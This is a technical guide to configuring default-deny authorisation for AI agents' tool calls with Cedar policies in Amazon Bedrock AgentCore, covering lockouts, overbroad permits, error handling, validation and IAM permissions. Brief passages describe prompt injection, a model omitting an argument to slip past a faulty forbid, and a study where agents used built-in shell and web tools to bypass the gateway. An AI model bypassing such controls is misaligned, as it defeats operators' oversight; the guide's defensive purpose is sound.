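# Common mistakes when first deploying default-deny authorisation for AI agents

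## How default-deny authorisation for an AI agent works

Default-deny authorisation limits what an AI agent can do. A rule engine sits between the agent and its tools and refuses every request that no rule permits. Firewalls have long handled network traffic this way, and several companies now offer the same arrangement for agents. The main example here is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), because it has the fullest public record of early failures. Much of the trouble on a first deployment arises because a single call needs several separate permissions, which are kept in different places.

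### Agents, tools and the gateway

Here, an agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments. The model only produces text, including the text of these requests. The surrounding program sends each request to be run and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step.

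A customer-service agent for an online shop might have three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. When a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken, the model calls the lookup tool, reads the order, calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and then emails the customer. Agents are useful because nobody has to write that sequence in advance, but this is also why each call should be checked.

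Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. The agent sends a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and runs a tool by sending `tools/call`. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. MCP's main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when a new version was released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, the tool's name also travels in a header of the web request, so a gateway can authorise on the name without parsing the message body. A rule about money, such as a refund limit, also needs the call's arguments, which contain the amount.

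The agent's tool calls pass through a service called the gateway, which enforces the decision to allow or deny each one. In AgentCore, the gateway gives the agent a single address for many tools. AWS calls anything behind the gateway a "target", which can be a web API, another MCP server, or a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on request). The policy engine is a service that stores the rules and decides whether to allow each request. One engine can serve several gateways and, according to AWS's *Policy Overview*, can hold up to 1,000 policies.

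### The refund permit

AgentCore's rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. Every Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who is making the request), an action (what they want to do), a resource (what they want to act on) and a context (other facts about the request). AWS's *Schema constraints* defines these parts more narrowly for agents. The principal is a signed-in user or an AWS identity, each tool is an action, the resource is always a gateway, and the context holds the arguments of the tool call.

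A permit for the shop's refunds might look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop gateway's identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "customer-service" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

This rule lets a signed-in caller with the role "customer-service" issue a refund through one specific gateway if the amount is under $500. The action name joins the target's name to the tool's name with three underscores. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* sets out this format, but several of AWS's own sample policies use only two. The comparison is strict, so the rule does not permit a refund of exactly $500. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gets this wrong, giving the requirement as "$500 or less" but writing the rule with `< 500`.

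Cedar has two kinds of policy, permit and forbid. It denies a request if any forbid matches, and allows it if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. If nothing matches, it denies the request. The order of the policies makes no difference. With only the permit above in force, the shop's agent could refund a customer but could not look up the order or send the email. An engine with no policies blocks every tool. A forbid on the refund tool would stop all refunds at once, whatever the permits allow.

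### The path of one call

Suppose the model settles on a refund of $450. The call then goes through these steps:

1. Before any of this, the program has signed in with an identity provider and received a token, a signed record of who the caller is and what roles it holds.
2. The agent requests the list of tools. The gateway works out which tools the policies would refuse whatever the arguments, and leaves them off the list, so the model never sees them.
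3. The model proposes the refund. The program sends a `tools/call` request with the order number, the amount and the token.
4. The gateway assembles a Cedar request. The token supplies the principal, the tool's name supplies the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the arguments go into the context.
5. The policy engine compares this request with the policies. The role matches and 450 is below 500, so the engine returns "allow".
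6. The gateway calls the refund function, using its own credentials, and passes the result back to the agent.

If the amount were $750, the refund function would not run and the agent would receive an error. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* quotes one such error, "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", which came with a note that there were "no determining policies". This means that no permit had matched.

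Some facts in the request are more trustworthy than others. The role comes from the token, which the model cannot alter. The order number and the amount come from the model, which may have misread the order or been tricked by the customer's message. AWS draws this distinction in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* and presents the rule as a way to restrict the model's arguments to permitted values. But a permitted value can still be wrong. For example, the rule allows a $450 refund even if nobody returned the order.

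### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the limit into the model's instructions ("never refund $500 or more") would be simpler but vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Models do not reliably tell commands from data, and AWS concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Matt Silverlock of the network company Cloudflare takes the same view of prompts in *The Agent Access Model*, arguing that a limit does not count as a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

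Models vary in how well they resist such attacks. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 language models against eight attack scenarios from a published collection of agent incidents. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. An organisation therefore has good reason to want an authorisation check whose result does not depend on which model it uses.

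AWS considers other options. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty but also most of the reason for using an agent. Human approval suits critical operations, but people tire of it when they must approve everything. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than prompts but hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. A gateway puts the checks in one place, outside both the agent and the tools.

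The gateway controls only the actions that pass through it. Kodathala also tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on, and the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. For a similar reason, Silverlock recommends additional rules for the agent's outgoing network connections.

### Who needs permission to do what

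A call succeeds only if the caller's identity, the policy, the gateway's own cloud permissions and the tool's permissions all allow it, so a permit alone is not enough.

The gateway must accept the caller before the policy engine applies the Cedar rules. Administrators can switch off the check on callers. *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, an AWS tutorial, does so for simplicity and advises readers to secure the gateway in production. The tutorial's gateway caps refunds at just under $1,000 but takes requests from anyone who can reach its address.

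Identity and access management (IAM) is the cloud provider's own system of permissions for people and services. It is separate from the Cedar policies, and a permit in one grants nothing in the other. The gateway uses an IAM identity, called its execution role, to query the policy engine and to run tools. To run a refund function on Lambda, for example, that role needs the `lambda:InvokeFunction` permission, according to AWS's guidance on outbound authorisation.

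The tool may have its own access controls. In *Prerequisites to set up a gateway*, which dates from AgentCore's preview period, AWS reminds readers to grant the gateway access in the Lambda function's own policy as well. Other tools require different credentials. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* lists API keys and OAuth tokens (a common way of delegating access on the web) alongside the gateway's role, and the choice depends on the type of target.

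Administrators use a different IAM identity, the management role, to create and change gateways and policies. This role isn't used when the agent makes a call. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* distinguishes the two roles, which matters when fixing a permissions problem because adding a permission to the wrong role won't solve it.

| Who | Needs permission to | Where an administrator grants it |
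| --- | --- | --- |
| The caller | Reach the gateway | The gateway's inbound authorisation settings |
| The caller | Run this tool with these arguments | A permit in the policy engine |
| The gateway, through its execution role | Consult the policy engine, run tools, write logs and fetch stored secrets | IAM permissions on the execution role |
| The gateway, at the tool's end | Use the tool | The tool's own policy, or a key or token that the tool accepts |
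| An administrator, through the management role | Create and change gateways, engines and policies, and assign the execution role to a gateway | IAM permissions on the management role |

In the shop, a refund fails unless someone has written a permit that allows it and the execution role has IAM permission to run the refund function.

### AgentCore Policy and its neighbours

AWS released the feature as a preview on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and made it generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). From the start, administrators could run an engine in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with temporal policies, whose decisions depend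 on earlier events in the same session (InfoQ, 2026). Existing Cedar policies still work under Dogwood, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and the default is still to deny.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview, sits between an MCP client and its tool servers and evaluates each call before it runs. A sample policy from Microsoft also denies by default, with the setting `default_action: deny`. Unlike Cedar, the toolkit lets a team choose what happens when rules conflict. The team can let any denial win, let any permission win, or go by priority or by how specific the rule is. A team that moves its rules from one default-deny product to another should therefore check whether a matching forbid still overrides every permit.

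In Silverlock's proposed architecture for Cloudflare, a tool call goes ahead only if the policy for that task names it. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, can also apply Cedar rules before each tool call. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* reports that the framework denies every tool if it cannot identify the caller, which newcomers may not expect.

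### Four families of mistake

Teams adopting these systems tend to make four mistakes. First, they omit permissions that the enforcement service itself needs. The shop's refund permit may be correct, for example, while its execution role lacks permission to query the engine. Second, they block legitimate work, for example by forgetting a permit for the order lookup, or they lock out the administrators who would have to fix the problem. Third, they write permits that are too broad, such as one giving the customer-service role every tool on the gateway with no limit on the amount. Fourth, they check each call separately even though agents chain calls together, so ten refunds of $450 each pass a $500 limit but pay out $4,500 in total.

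## What the evaluation rules imply before any agent runs

Many of these mistakes follow from the decision rule alone, so a team can find them on paper before it connects an agent. A policy matches a request when its scope (the part that names the principal, action and resource) fits the request, every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. The decision rule described earlier can then be written as:

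```
allow  =  (at least one permit matches)  AND  (no forbid matches)
deny   =  (no permit matches)  OR  (at least one forbid matches)
```

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) define the rule this way in *Cedar*. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that Cedar's design conforms to it. Under this rule, adding a permit never blocks a request that was allowed, and adding a forbid never allows one that was blocked. Deleting forbids can't make up for a missing permit, and adding permits can't allow a call that matches a forbid.

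### Six requests to the shop

Suppose the shop's engine holds three policies. The lookup permit lets callers with the customer-service role look up orders. The refund permit is the one shown earlier, for amounts under $500. The returns forbid should stop refunds on goods that the customer has kept, and it relies on `returned`, an optional true-or-false argument of the refund tool:

```
forbid(
  principal,
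  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop gateway's identifier>"
)
unless { context.input.returned == true };
```

A caller with the customer-service role then makes six requests.

| Request | Matching permit | Matching forbid | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an order | Lookup permit | None | Allow |
| Refund $450, `returned` is true | Refund permit | None | Allow |
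| Refund $500, `returned` is true | None | None | Deny |
| Refund $450, `returned` is false | Refund permit | Returns forbid | Deny |
| Send an email | None | None | Deny |
| Refund $450, `returned` left out | Refund permit | None (the returns forbid raises an error) | Allow |

The $500 refund and the email fail because no permit matches, so the fix is to write a permit or widen an existing one. The $450 refund on goods the customer kept fails because a forbid matches, and a new permit would not change that. The error message shows which case applies. When no permit matches, AgentCore may return the note about "no determining policies" quoted earlier or, as AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows, the message "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)".

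In the last row the shop pays a refund that it meant to stop, because Cedar ignores a policy that raises an error.

### Rules that lock out legitimate work

If a team attaches an empty policy engine to a working gateway and enforces its decisions, it cuts off every tool at once, because the engine contains no permit. AWS's integration guide avoids this by telling teams to create the policies first and attach the engine last.

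A set made only of forbids also denies every request, though this is less obvious because the set looks like a list of exceptions. The guide lists this as a common pitfall, using the example of a lone policy that forbids amounts over $1,000. The author presumably expects smaller amounts to go through, but nothing permits them. Adding an `unless` clause doesn't help. If the returns forbid were the shop's only policy, it would not apply to a refund with `returned` set to true, but the refund would still be denied because no policy permits it. AWS explains in its description of Cedar that the clause marks where a forbid does not apply and grants no permission.

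Adding a tool creates a smaller lockout, because permits that name the existing tools don't cover the new one. If the shop adds a tool for printing return labels, the agent can't use it until someone writes a permit for it, even though the tool works.

A permit can also name an action that doesn't exist. Cedar compares the whole name, so `ShopTools__issue_refund`, with two underscores, doesn't match `ShopTools___issue_refund`, with three. Copying from the documentation can easily cause this mistake. The Cedar samples in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* use two underscores, while those in AWS's *Common policy patterns* use three. A single worked example in the integration guide registers a target called `RefundTool`, writes a permit for `RefundTarget___process_refund`, then tests it by calling `RefundTool__process_refund`. Neither name matches the tool's correct name, `RefundTool___process_refund`.

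The same mistake in a forbid has the opposite effect. If an administrator tries to suspend refunds with a forbid that has two underscores in the action name, the forbid never matches and refunds continue.

The principal's type must also fit the way callers sign in. A gateway that uses OAuth presents each caller as an `OAuthUser`, and one that uses AWS identities presents each caller as an `IamEntity`. The shop's refund permit begins with `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser`, so on a gateway of the second type it would match nobody. Changing the type name isn't enough, because, as AWS explains in its schema page, an `IamEntity` has no tags and so no `role` to test. The author has to match on the caller's identifier instead, for example with this condition:

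```
principal.id like "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/CustomerService*"
```

A team that changes a gateway's sign-in method has to rewrite every policy that depends on the principal. Forbid policies need the most care because one that blocks a suspended user by username would stop blocking anyone, whereas an outdated permit policy would lock out legitimate users, who would complain.

### When a policy raises an error

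Evaluating a Cedar policy can produce true, false or an error. According to Cedar's documentation, the scope can never raise an error, but a condition can, for example when it reads a field that the request lacks or compares a string with a number. Cedar then ignores the policy when it decides, so an error in a permit policy may lock out legitimate callers, and an error in a forbid policy can let through requests that the policy was meant to block.

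Ian Mckay's blog post *Cedar* (One Cloud Please, 2023) describes a case of the second kind. One policy permits all connections, and another forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For calls from outside the administrative network, the application omits that field instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy then raises an error on exactly the calls it should stop, so Cedar allows them. The shop's forbid policy for returns has the same flaw, and it is worse there because the model fills in the arguments and can get round the rule by omitting one.

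The post also describes a permit that fails only in an emergency. The permit allows a login if the caller is at the primary site or is a special emergency user, but its condition misspells the attribute that marks the emergency user. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so every login from the primary site succeeds and nobody notices the typo. When the primary site is unavailable, Cedar reaches the misspelt attribute, raises an error and refuses the emergency user.

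The usual advice is to test that a field or tag exists before reading it. In the returns forbid, that means writing `context.input has returned && context.input.returned == true`. Whether this test changes the decision depends on where it appears. The table assumes a policy with one simple condition on a field missing from the request.

| Position of the condition | Without the existence test | With the existence test |
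| --- | --- | --- |
| `permit ... when` | Grants nothing | Grants nothing |
| `permit ... unless` | Grants nothing | Grants access |
| `forbid ... when` | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing |
| `forbid ... unless` | Blocks nothing | Blocks the call |

The existence test fixes the forbid policy on returns, which now blocks any refund where `returned` is missing. In a permit policy with an `unless` clause, however, the same test widens access. A sample in AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* turns "Allow all actions unless user is suspended" into a permit with `unless { principal.suspended == true }`. AgentCore's schema doesn't allow custom attributes on an `OAuthUser`, so the policy author would have to use a tag instead. With an existence test on that tag, every caller whose token has no `suspended` entry could use every tool. That may be what the policy author wants, but only if the identity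 provider reliably adds the entry when it suspends someone.

Cedar skips any policy that raises an error, and its source code has no other mode as of version 4.11.0. Cedar's designers considered denying the request instead. The documentation argues against this because an application running well with 100 policies could start refusing everything due to a fault in the 101st. It adds that applications can read the errors in the response and apply a stricter rule.

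In August, Cerbos, a competing policy engine, added a strict mode in which an error denies only the actions that depend on the faulty expression, and the rest of the policy works as before. *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* (Olivier, 2026) explains that the old behaviour was safe for rules that allow but not for rules that deny, where a broken expression "quietly widens access instead of narrowing it". Strict mode answers much of the objection about the 101st policy, since one fault no longer stops everything. But it is off by default, so a new Cerbos user has the same problem as a Cedar user until someone turns it on. AWS describes Cedar's engine as the part of AgentCore that evaluates each call, so teams using AgentCore should expect it to skip faulty policies too.

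### Permits that allow too much

The quickest way out of a lockout is a permit with no restrictions. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, starts from one:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway_arn>"
);
```

The article notes that this policy alone lets every authenticated user call any tool. It then adds a forbid that blocks insurance policyholders from a summary of claims. The result is correct for the tools in the example, but the gateway no longer denies by default. If someone later adds a tool that deletes claims, policyholders can call it immediately. If the permits named each tool instead, forgetting to update the policy would leave the new tool unusable, and somebody would report it.

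Leaving out the resource broadens a permit further. AWS explains that policies apply to every gateway that uses the engine, provided the scope matches. If the shop's test and production gateways share an engine, a permit written for testing with a bare `resource` also applies in production. The integration guide's correction for the forbid-only mistake has this problem, because it permits any principal to take any action on any resource when the amount is $1,000 or less. A reader who copies it to end a lockout may open a payments tool to everyone.

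Writing a broad permit and narrowing it with forbids also depends on the author thinking of every bad case. In an example from AWS, *Writing policies in natural language* pairs a permit that lets all users view a model's results with a forbid that blocks viewing when `sensitivity` is "high". A call with "High" or "restricted" in that field would pass, if the tool accepts such values. Further down the page is a safer version in plain English, which allows viewing only when the sensitivity is low or medium, so a call with an unexpected value is denied.

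Conditions on numbers often have an upper limit but no lower one. The shop's permit requires `context.input.amount < 500`, and −450 satisfies it. The refund function might reject a negative amount, or it might charge the customer. Adding `context.input.amount > 0` to the permit sets the missing lower limit. AWS's samples also lack one, including a recent sample in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that allows refunds of $2,500 or less. A sample in the integration guide has a lower limit but no upper one, so managers can approve decisions of any value above $100,000.

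The limit also has to be in the same units as the tool's amounts. If the refund tool counts in cents, the shop's limit of 500 is $5, and almost every refund fails. If the author assumes cents and writes 50000, but the tool counts in dollars, the limit is $50,000. Cedar also treats an argument declared as `number` as a decimal, which needs a different comparison from `<`.

Text patterns can match more than intended. One sample in the integration guide permits transfers when the token's scope is `like "*payment:process*"`, where each asterisk stands for any text. A read-only scope called `payment:processed:read` would also match. *Common policy patterns* uses `arn:aws:sts::*:assumed-role/AdminRole` to recognise an administrator, but AWS notes that this matches a role of that name in any AWS account. The policy therefore doesn't exclude outsiders who have a role with that name, though the gateway's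 check on callers may still block them.

### Tools that vanish from the agent's list

When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway has the caller's identity, each tool's name and its own identity, but not the arguments of any future call. It uses partial evaluation, filling in the known values and simplifying what remains. For a customer-service caller, the refund permit reduces to `context.input.amount < 500`. Some call could satisfy that condition, so the gateway keeps the refund tool on the list. For a warehouse worker, the role test is false, so the whole condition is false whatever the amount and the gateway leaves the tool out.

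With the shop's three policies, the customer-service agent sees the lookup and refund tools but not the email tool. AWS presents this as an added protection, because a model won't try to use a tool that isn't on its list. But it also makes a missing permit harder to notice. The model never calls the email tool, so the logs contain no refused call, and the agent may just tell the customer that it can't send email. An empty engine produces an empty list, which could easily be mistaken for a broken connection or a failed tool registration. Comparing the list the agent receives with the list of tools on the gateway is therefore a good first check.

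The gateway can also refuse a call to a tool on the list. It shows a tool if a call would succeed in at least some circumstances, and it checks the actual arguments later. For example, a customer-service agent can see the refund tool but have a $500 refund refused.

Filtering covers only tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts, which are reusable instructions, and resources, which are data such as files. According to AWS, the gateway lets requests for these through whatever the policies. If the shop published its customer records as an MCP resource, a default-deny policy engine would not protect them.

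### What validation and analysis catch

AgentCore runs two checks when someone creates a policy. Schema validation compares the policy with an automatically generated description of the tools and their arguments. Cedar Analysis then uses mathematical logic to look for policies, or combinations of policies, with a suspicious overall effect.

Validation checks that the policy makes sense for every permitted combination of action, principal type and resource type. It finds misspelt tool names, fields that don't exist, comparisons between a string and a number, and optional fields that a policy reads without first checking that they are present. It would therefore catch the flaw in the shop's returns forbid. Cutler and colleagues proved that a policy that passes validation won't raise most kinds of error if requests conform to the schema.

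Cedar's validation guide lists integer overflow as one of the exceptions. If a forbid adds two of the tool's arguments and the sum is too large for 64 bits, Cedar raises an error and skips the forbid, even though the policy passed validation. According to the guide, a schema change can also break policies that passed earlier. If a developer renames the refund tool's `amount` argument to `refund_amount`, any policy that still reads `amount` raises an error, so a permit stops granting refunds and a forbid stops limiting them. Cedar recommends reviewing existing policies after every schema change.

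Cedar Analysis translates policies into formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true. To test whether a permit can ever take effect, the solver searches for a request that the permit would allow. AWS gives the example of a permit that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". No such request exists, and the policy's author probably meant "or". In another example, a permit allows gold customers refunds under $100, while a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each policy is reasonable alone, but together they leave gold customers with no refunds. In tests on their own example policies, Cutler and colleagues found that the solver took 75 milliseconds on average for such checks.

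PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* lists the possible findings for policies that AgentCore drafts from plain English. VALID and INVALID report the result of the check, and NOT_TRANSLATABLE marks a sentence that AgentCore could not turn into Cedar. The other four describe extremes, and the shop could produce each of them.

| Finding | What it indicates | An example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
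| ALLOW_ALL | A permit that allows every request | The unrestricted permit that someone adds to end a lockout |
| ALLOW_NONE | A permit that can never allow anything | Refunds for callers whose one role is both "manager" and "customer-service" |
| DENY_ALL | A forbid that blocks every request | An emergency forbid on all tools |
| DENY_NONE | A forbid that can never block anything | A forbid on refunds that are over $1,000 and also under $500 |

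The policy author chooses what happens when validation produces a finding. AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes two modes. Under FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS, the default, AgentCore does not create the policy. Under IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS, it runs the checks but creates the policy anyway. AWS recommends the default for production and IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS only for authors who understand and accept the findings.

The strict mode may lead people to switch to the lax one. Cedar Analysis looks for policies such as unrestricted permits, so a reader who follows the insurance example could well have their policy rejected. Switching to IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS would get the policy accepted, but that setting ignores every finding, so if the author leaves it on, the next policy can go live with a misspelt tool name. AWS uses IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS in an example of a log-only policy, and a team that copies the example should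 validate the policy again before enforcing it.

Even in strict mode, a deployment script that stops at AgentCore's first response may report success when the policy doesn't exist. AgentCore creates policies in the background and first returns the status CREATING. Only a later query shows whether the policy became ACTIVE or ended as CREATE_FAILED, for instance because an action "is not defined in the schema for any associated gateway", as AWS's *Policy create and update* puts it. The failure means that somebody loses access if the policy was a permit, or that a restriction is missing if it was a forbid.

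The page's example of a successful policy would probably fail strict validation on a gateway that follows AWS's published schema. The policy forbids large refunds by testing `context.amount`, but the schema page puts a tool's arguments under `context.input`. Its action, `processRefund`, also lacks the target's name.

Other products may check less. Classmethod found that Strands Agents compares the action names in a policy with the real tools only if the developer supplies the list of tools. Otherwise it checks only the syntax, so a misspelt name passes.

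### Valid rules that are still wrong

Neither check tests whether a policy does what the business wants. The schema defines `amount` as a number, so `< 500`, `<= 500` and `< 5000` are all valid, and none of them allows everything or nothing. Both checks also fail to catch the missing lower limit. They don't catch misspelt roles either, because the schema doesn't list the roles that an identity provider might send. If the refund permit contains `customer_service` instead of `customer-service`, it passes validation but locks out the whole department.

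AWS's article on Dogwood says that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant" and leaves that judgement to the person responsible for the rule. Cedar Analysis can help by comparing two versions of a policy set and reporting where the new one is more permissive. In AWS's example, someone adds a second condition to the `unless` clause of a permit for bulk discounts. The exception then applies less often, so although the change looks like a restriction, an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old version refused. The comparison reveals this difference, but a person still has to decide whether it is an improvement.

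The remaining step is to write test requests with the decision each should receive, then run them. For the shop's refund permit, useful amounts would be 499, 500, 0 and −450. Other useful requests would omit `returned` or come from the wrong role. One Cloud Please also recommends testing calls that should succeed and calls that should fail.

AWS's sample code for such a test counts every policy denial as a success when combined with AWS's sample function for calling tools. The test, in the integration guide, counts a call as allowed unless it finds `isError` at the top level of the response. The function, on AWS's page on using a gateway, returns the whole response, and the same page shows that AgentCore puts `isError` one level down, inside `result`. Each request that should succeed therefore passes the test, even when the engine is empty and has refused them all.

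## Permissions the enforcement service itself needs

The gateway can refuse every call even when a team has written, validated and tested correct policies. It has to request a decision from the policy engine for each call, and its execution role needs the right IAM permissions to do so. Without them, the engine never applies the Cedar rules, so rewriting the rules won't help.

With an incomplete execution role, even the shop's $450 refund on returned goods fails, and so does every order lookup.

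When the gateway can't get a decision, it refuses the call. This is safer than what Cedar does, which is to skip a faulty forbid policy, but it stops all the agent's tools at once.

### Consulting the policy engine

According to AWS's guide to IAM permissions for the gateway, the execution role needs three permissions to use a policy engine, all with names that start with `bedrock-agentcore:`.

| Permission | What the gateway uses it for | What it must cover |
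| --- | --- | --- |
| `AuthorizeAction` | Getting a decision on a tool call | The gateway and the policy engine |
| `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` | Working out which tools a caller may see | The gateway and the policy engine |
| `GetPolicyEngine` | Reading the engine's configuration | The policy engine |

The last column matters because an IAM permission can apply to some resources and not others. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*, a role that limits a permission to particular resources must include every resource type the action requires. A role that allows `AuthorizeAction` on the shop's gateway but not on the policy engine therefore doesn't work. AWS lists this as one cause of errors in which the gateway can't find or access the engine. An administrator who sees such an error may wrongly conclude that the engine has been deleted.

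The access levels that the same reference assigns to actions can also mislead administrators. `GetPolicyEngine` has the level "Read", but `AuthorizeAction` and `PartiallyAuthorizeActions` have the level "Permissions management". An administrator might withhold that level from a service because it sounds like the power to grant access. A role that allows every "List", "Read" and "Write" action in AgentCore, but no "Permissions management" actions, can't get policy decisions.

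AWS describes the symptoms of the missing permissions together, but the definitions suggest that each missing permission has a different effect. Without `PartiallyAuthorizeActions`, the agent can't get its list of tools, though a direct call to a named tool might still succeed. Without `AuthorizeAction`, the agent could see the refund tool, but every call to it would fail. A good test therefore lists the tools and calls one.

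The two tests in AWS's tutorial only make direct calls, so neither would reveal that the agent can't list its tools. One requests a $500 refund, which should succeed, and the other requests a $2,000 refund, which should fail. The $2,000 refund would also fail if the role had no policy permissions at all, so only the $500 test can reveal a problem with the role.

An execution role also needs a trust policy, which specifies who can assume the role. AWS's sample lets AgentCore assume it, but only for one account and one region, `us-east-1`. If a team copies the sample in another region without changing the region in the policy, AgentCore can't assume the role, whatever permissions the role has. The narrower sample on AWS's older prerequisites page accepts only gateways whose identifiers start with a given name, so a team that reuses the role for a new gateway may have to edit the trust policy.

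### What the failure looks like

AWS describes two symptoms of an incomplete execution role. Attaching a policy engine to an existing gateway produces the error "InternalServerException - Policy evaluation failed", and the gateway denies every tool call even though permits exist.

The name `InternalServerException` is misleading here. AWS's *Errors* defines it as an internal server error with status code 500, the usual code for a fault on the provider's side. It lists a lack of permission separately, as an `AccessDeniedException` with code 403. A team that sees an `InternalServerException` might reasonably wait for AWS to fix an outage when the fault is a setting in the team's own account.

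An ordinary policy denial produces a different message, which in AWS's example begins "AuthorizeActionException - Tool Execution Denied". That message points to a problem with the policies, whereas "Policy evaluation failed" points to the execution role. But AWS doesn't show the message that callers get with the blanket denials, so the role is worth checking whenever every tool fails at once.

An engineer at Classmethod ran into this fault within days of the preview in December 2025, so it happens outside AWS's own testing. But the troubleshooting guide doesn't show how common it is. AWS gives no counts, and it may have added the entry after one support request or after thousands. The same limit applies to the other gaps described below.

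### Gateways that start without the permissions

According to AWS's permissions guide, a team that writes its own execution role for a gateway has to add the policy permissions itself. A role created by the AgentCore command-line tool also needs them added, because it lets the gateway run its targets and authenticate to them, but not consult a policy engine. The guide adds that attaching an engine through the console may leave the role unchanged.

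Other accounts of the command-line tool differ:

- AWS's *Authorization for the default gateway and target created by the AgentCore CLI*, as it stood in April 2026, gives the gateway's role a managed policy called `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`. A role with full access to AgentCore should already include the policy permissions.
- AWS's tutorial uses the tool to attach an engine in enforcing mode and expects a refund to succeed straight away. It doesn't mention the policy permissions.
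- Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, reports that a preview version of the tool grants the permissions automatically when it creates the policy engine from scratch. To attach an engine to an existing gateway, Jinno had to add them by hand.

The tool may have changed between versions. Either way, a team shouldn't infer a role's permissions from how someone created it, when reading them in IAM takes only a minute or two. Existing gateways are the most important to check, since AWS and Jinno both warn about them.

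When an administrator adds a tool through the console or the command line, AgentCore attaches the permissions for that tool to the gateway's role, according to AWS's guidance on outbound authorisation. These permissions do not cover access to the policy engine. A gateway might therefore work for months and then fail when the team attaches an engine, and the team would naturally suspect its new policies rather than the missing permissions.

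AWS's terminology makes the fix harder to find. The permissions belong on the gateway's execution role, which someone chose when creating the gateway. But in its permissions guide, AWS tells anyone who attached an engine through the console to add them to the gateway's "Service-Linked Role". Elsewhere in AWS, that term means a role that the service defines and customers can't edit.

### A fault that a log-only trial can hide

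AWS advises teams to start in log-only mode and enforce their policies later. But it warns that if the execution role lacks the `GetPolicyEngine` permission, the engine can appear to work in log-only mode while failing without a proper error message. The failure becomes visible only when the team turns on enforcement.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* says the gateway takes no action on the engine's decisions in this mode. Calls would therefore presumably go through even if the engine decided nothing, and users wouldn't notice. Once the gateway requires the engine's permission, a missing decision blocks the call.

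The debugging tips in the permissions guide tell readers to switch to enforcement "only after verifying all permissions work in LOG_ONLY mode", although the same guide warns that log-only mode can conceal a missing permission. A team can guard against this by checking the role's permissions directly and then sending a call that its policies should refuse, such as a $500 refund. If the traces show a decision to deny, the engine is evaluating calls. If they show no decision, the team can't infer anything about its policies from the absence of recorded denials.

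A missing permission probably has different effects under AgentCore's two log-only settings. One setting applies to the whole engine, and the other to a single policy in an engine that enforces the rest. Under the single-policy setting, the gateway still relies on the engine's decision for every call, so a missing permission should cause failures immediately.

The permissions guide also refers to "ENFORCED" mode, but the gateway accepts only `ENFORCE` and `LOG_ONLY`. Anyone who copies the guide's spelling into a deployment script will have to correct it.

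### The administrators' own role

The management role also needs `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeGateway`, because AgentCore calls the gateway on the administrator's behalf to validate the action names in a new or updated policy. If the role lacks this permission, the resulting error is misleading.

Without that permission, policy creation fails with the status CREATE_FAILED and the message "Insufficient permissions to call gateway". AWS notes that this error occurs even when the gateway's execution role has all the permissions it needs. An administrator may still add permissions to that role because the message names the gateway.

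The permission's name adds to the confusion. "Invoke gateway" sounds like something only agents do, so a security reviewer might remove it from the management role. It is also in the "Permissions management" level, while `CreatePolicy` is in "Write", so an administrator with all the "Write" actions could submit a policy that then fails.

Granting administrators `InvokeGateway` also lets them send tool calls to gateways that identify callers through IAM. A permit that names no particular principal would then apply to administrators too. AWS's sample management role grants the permission on every gateway in the account and region, but AWS's fix for this error grants it on only one.

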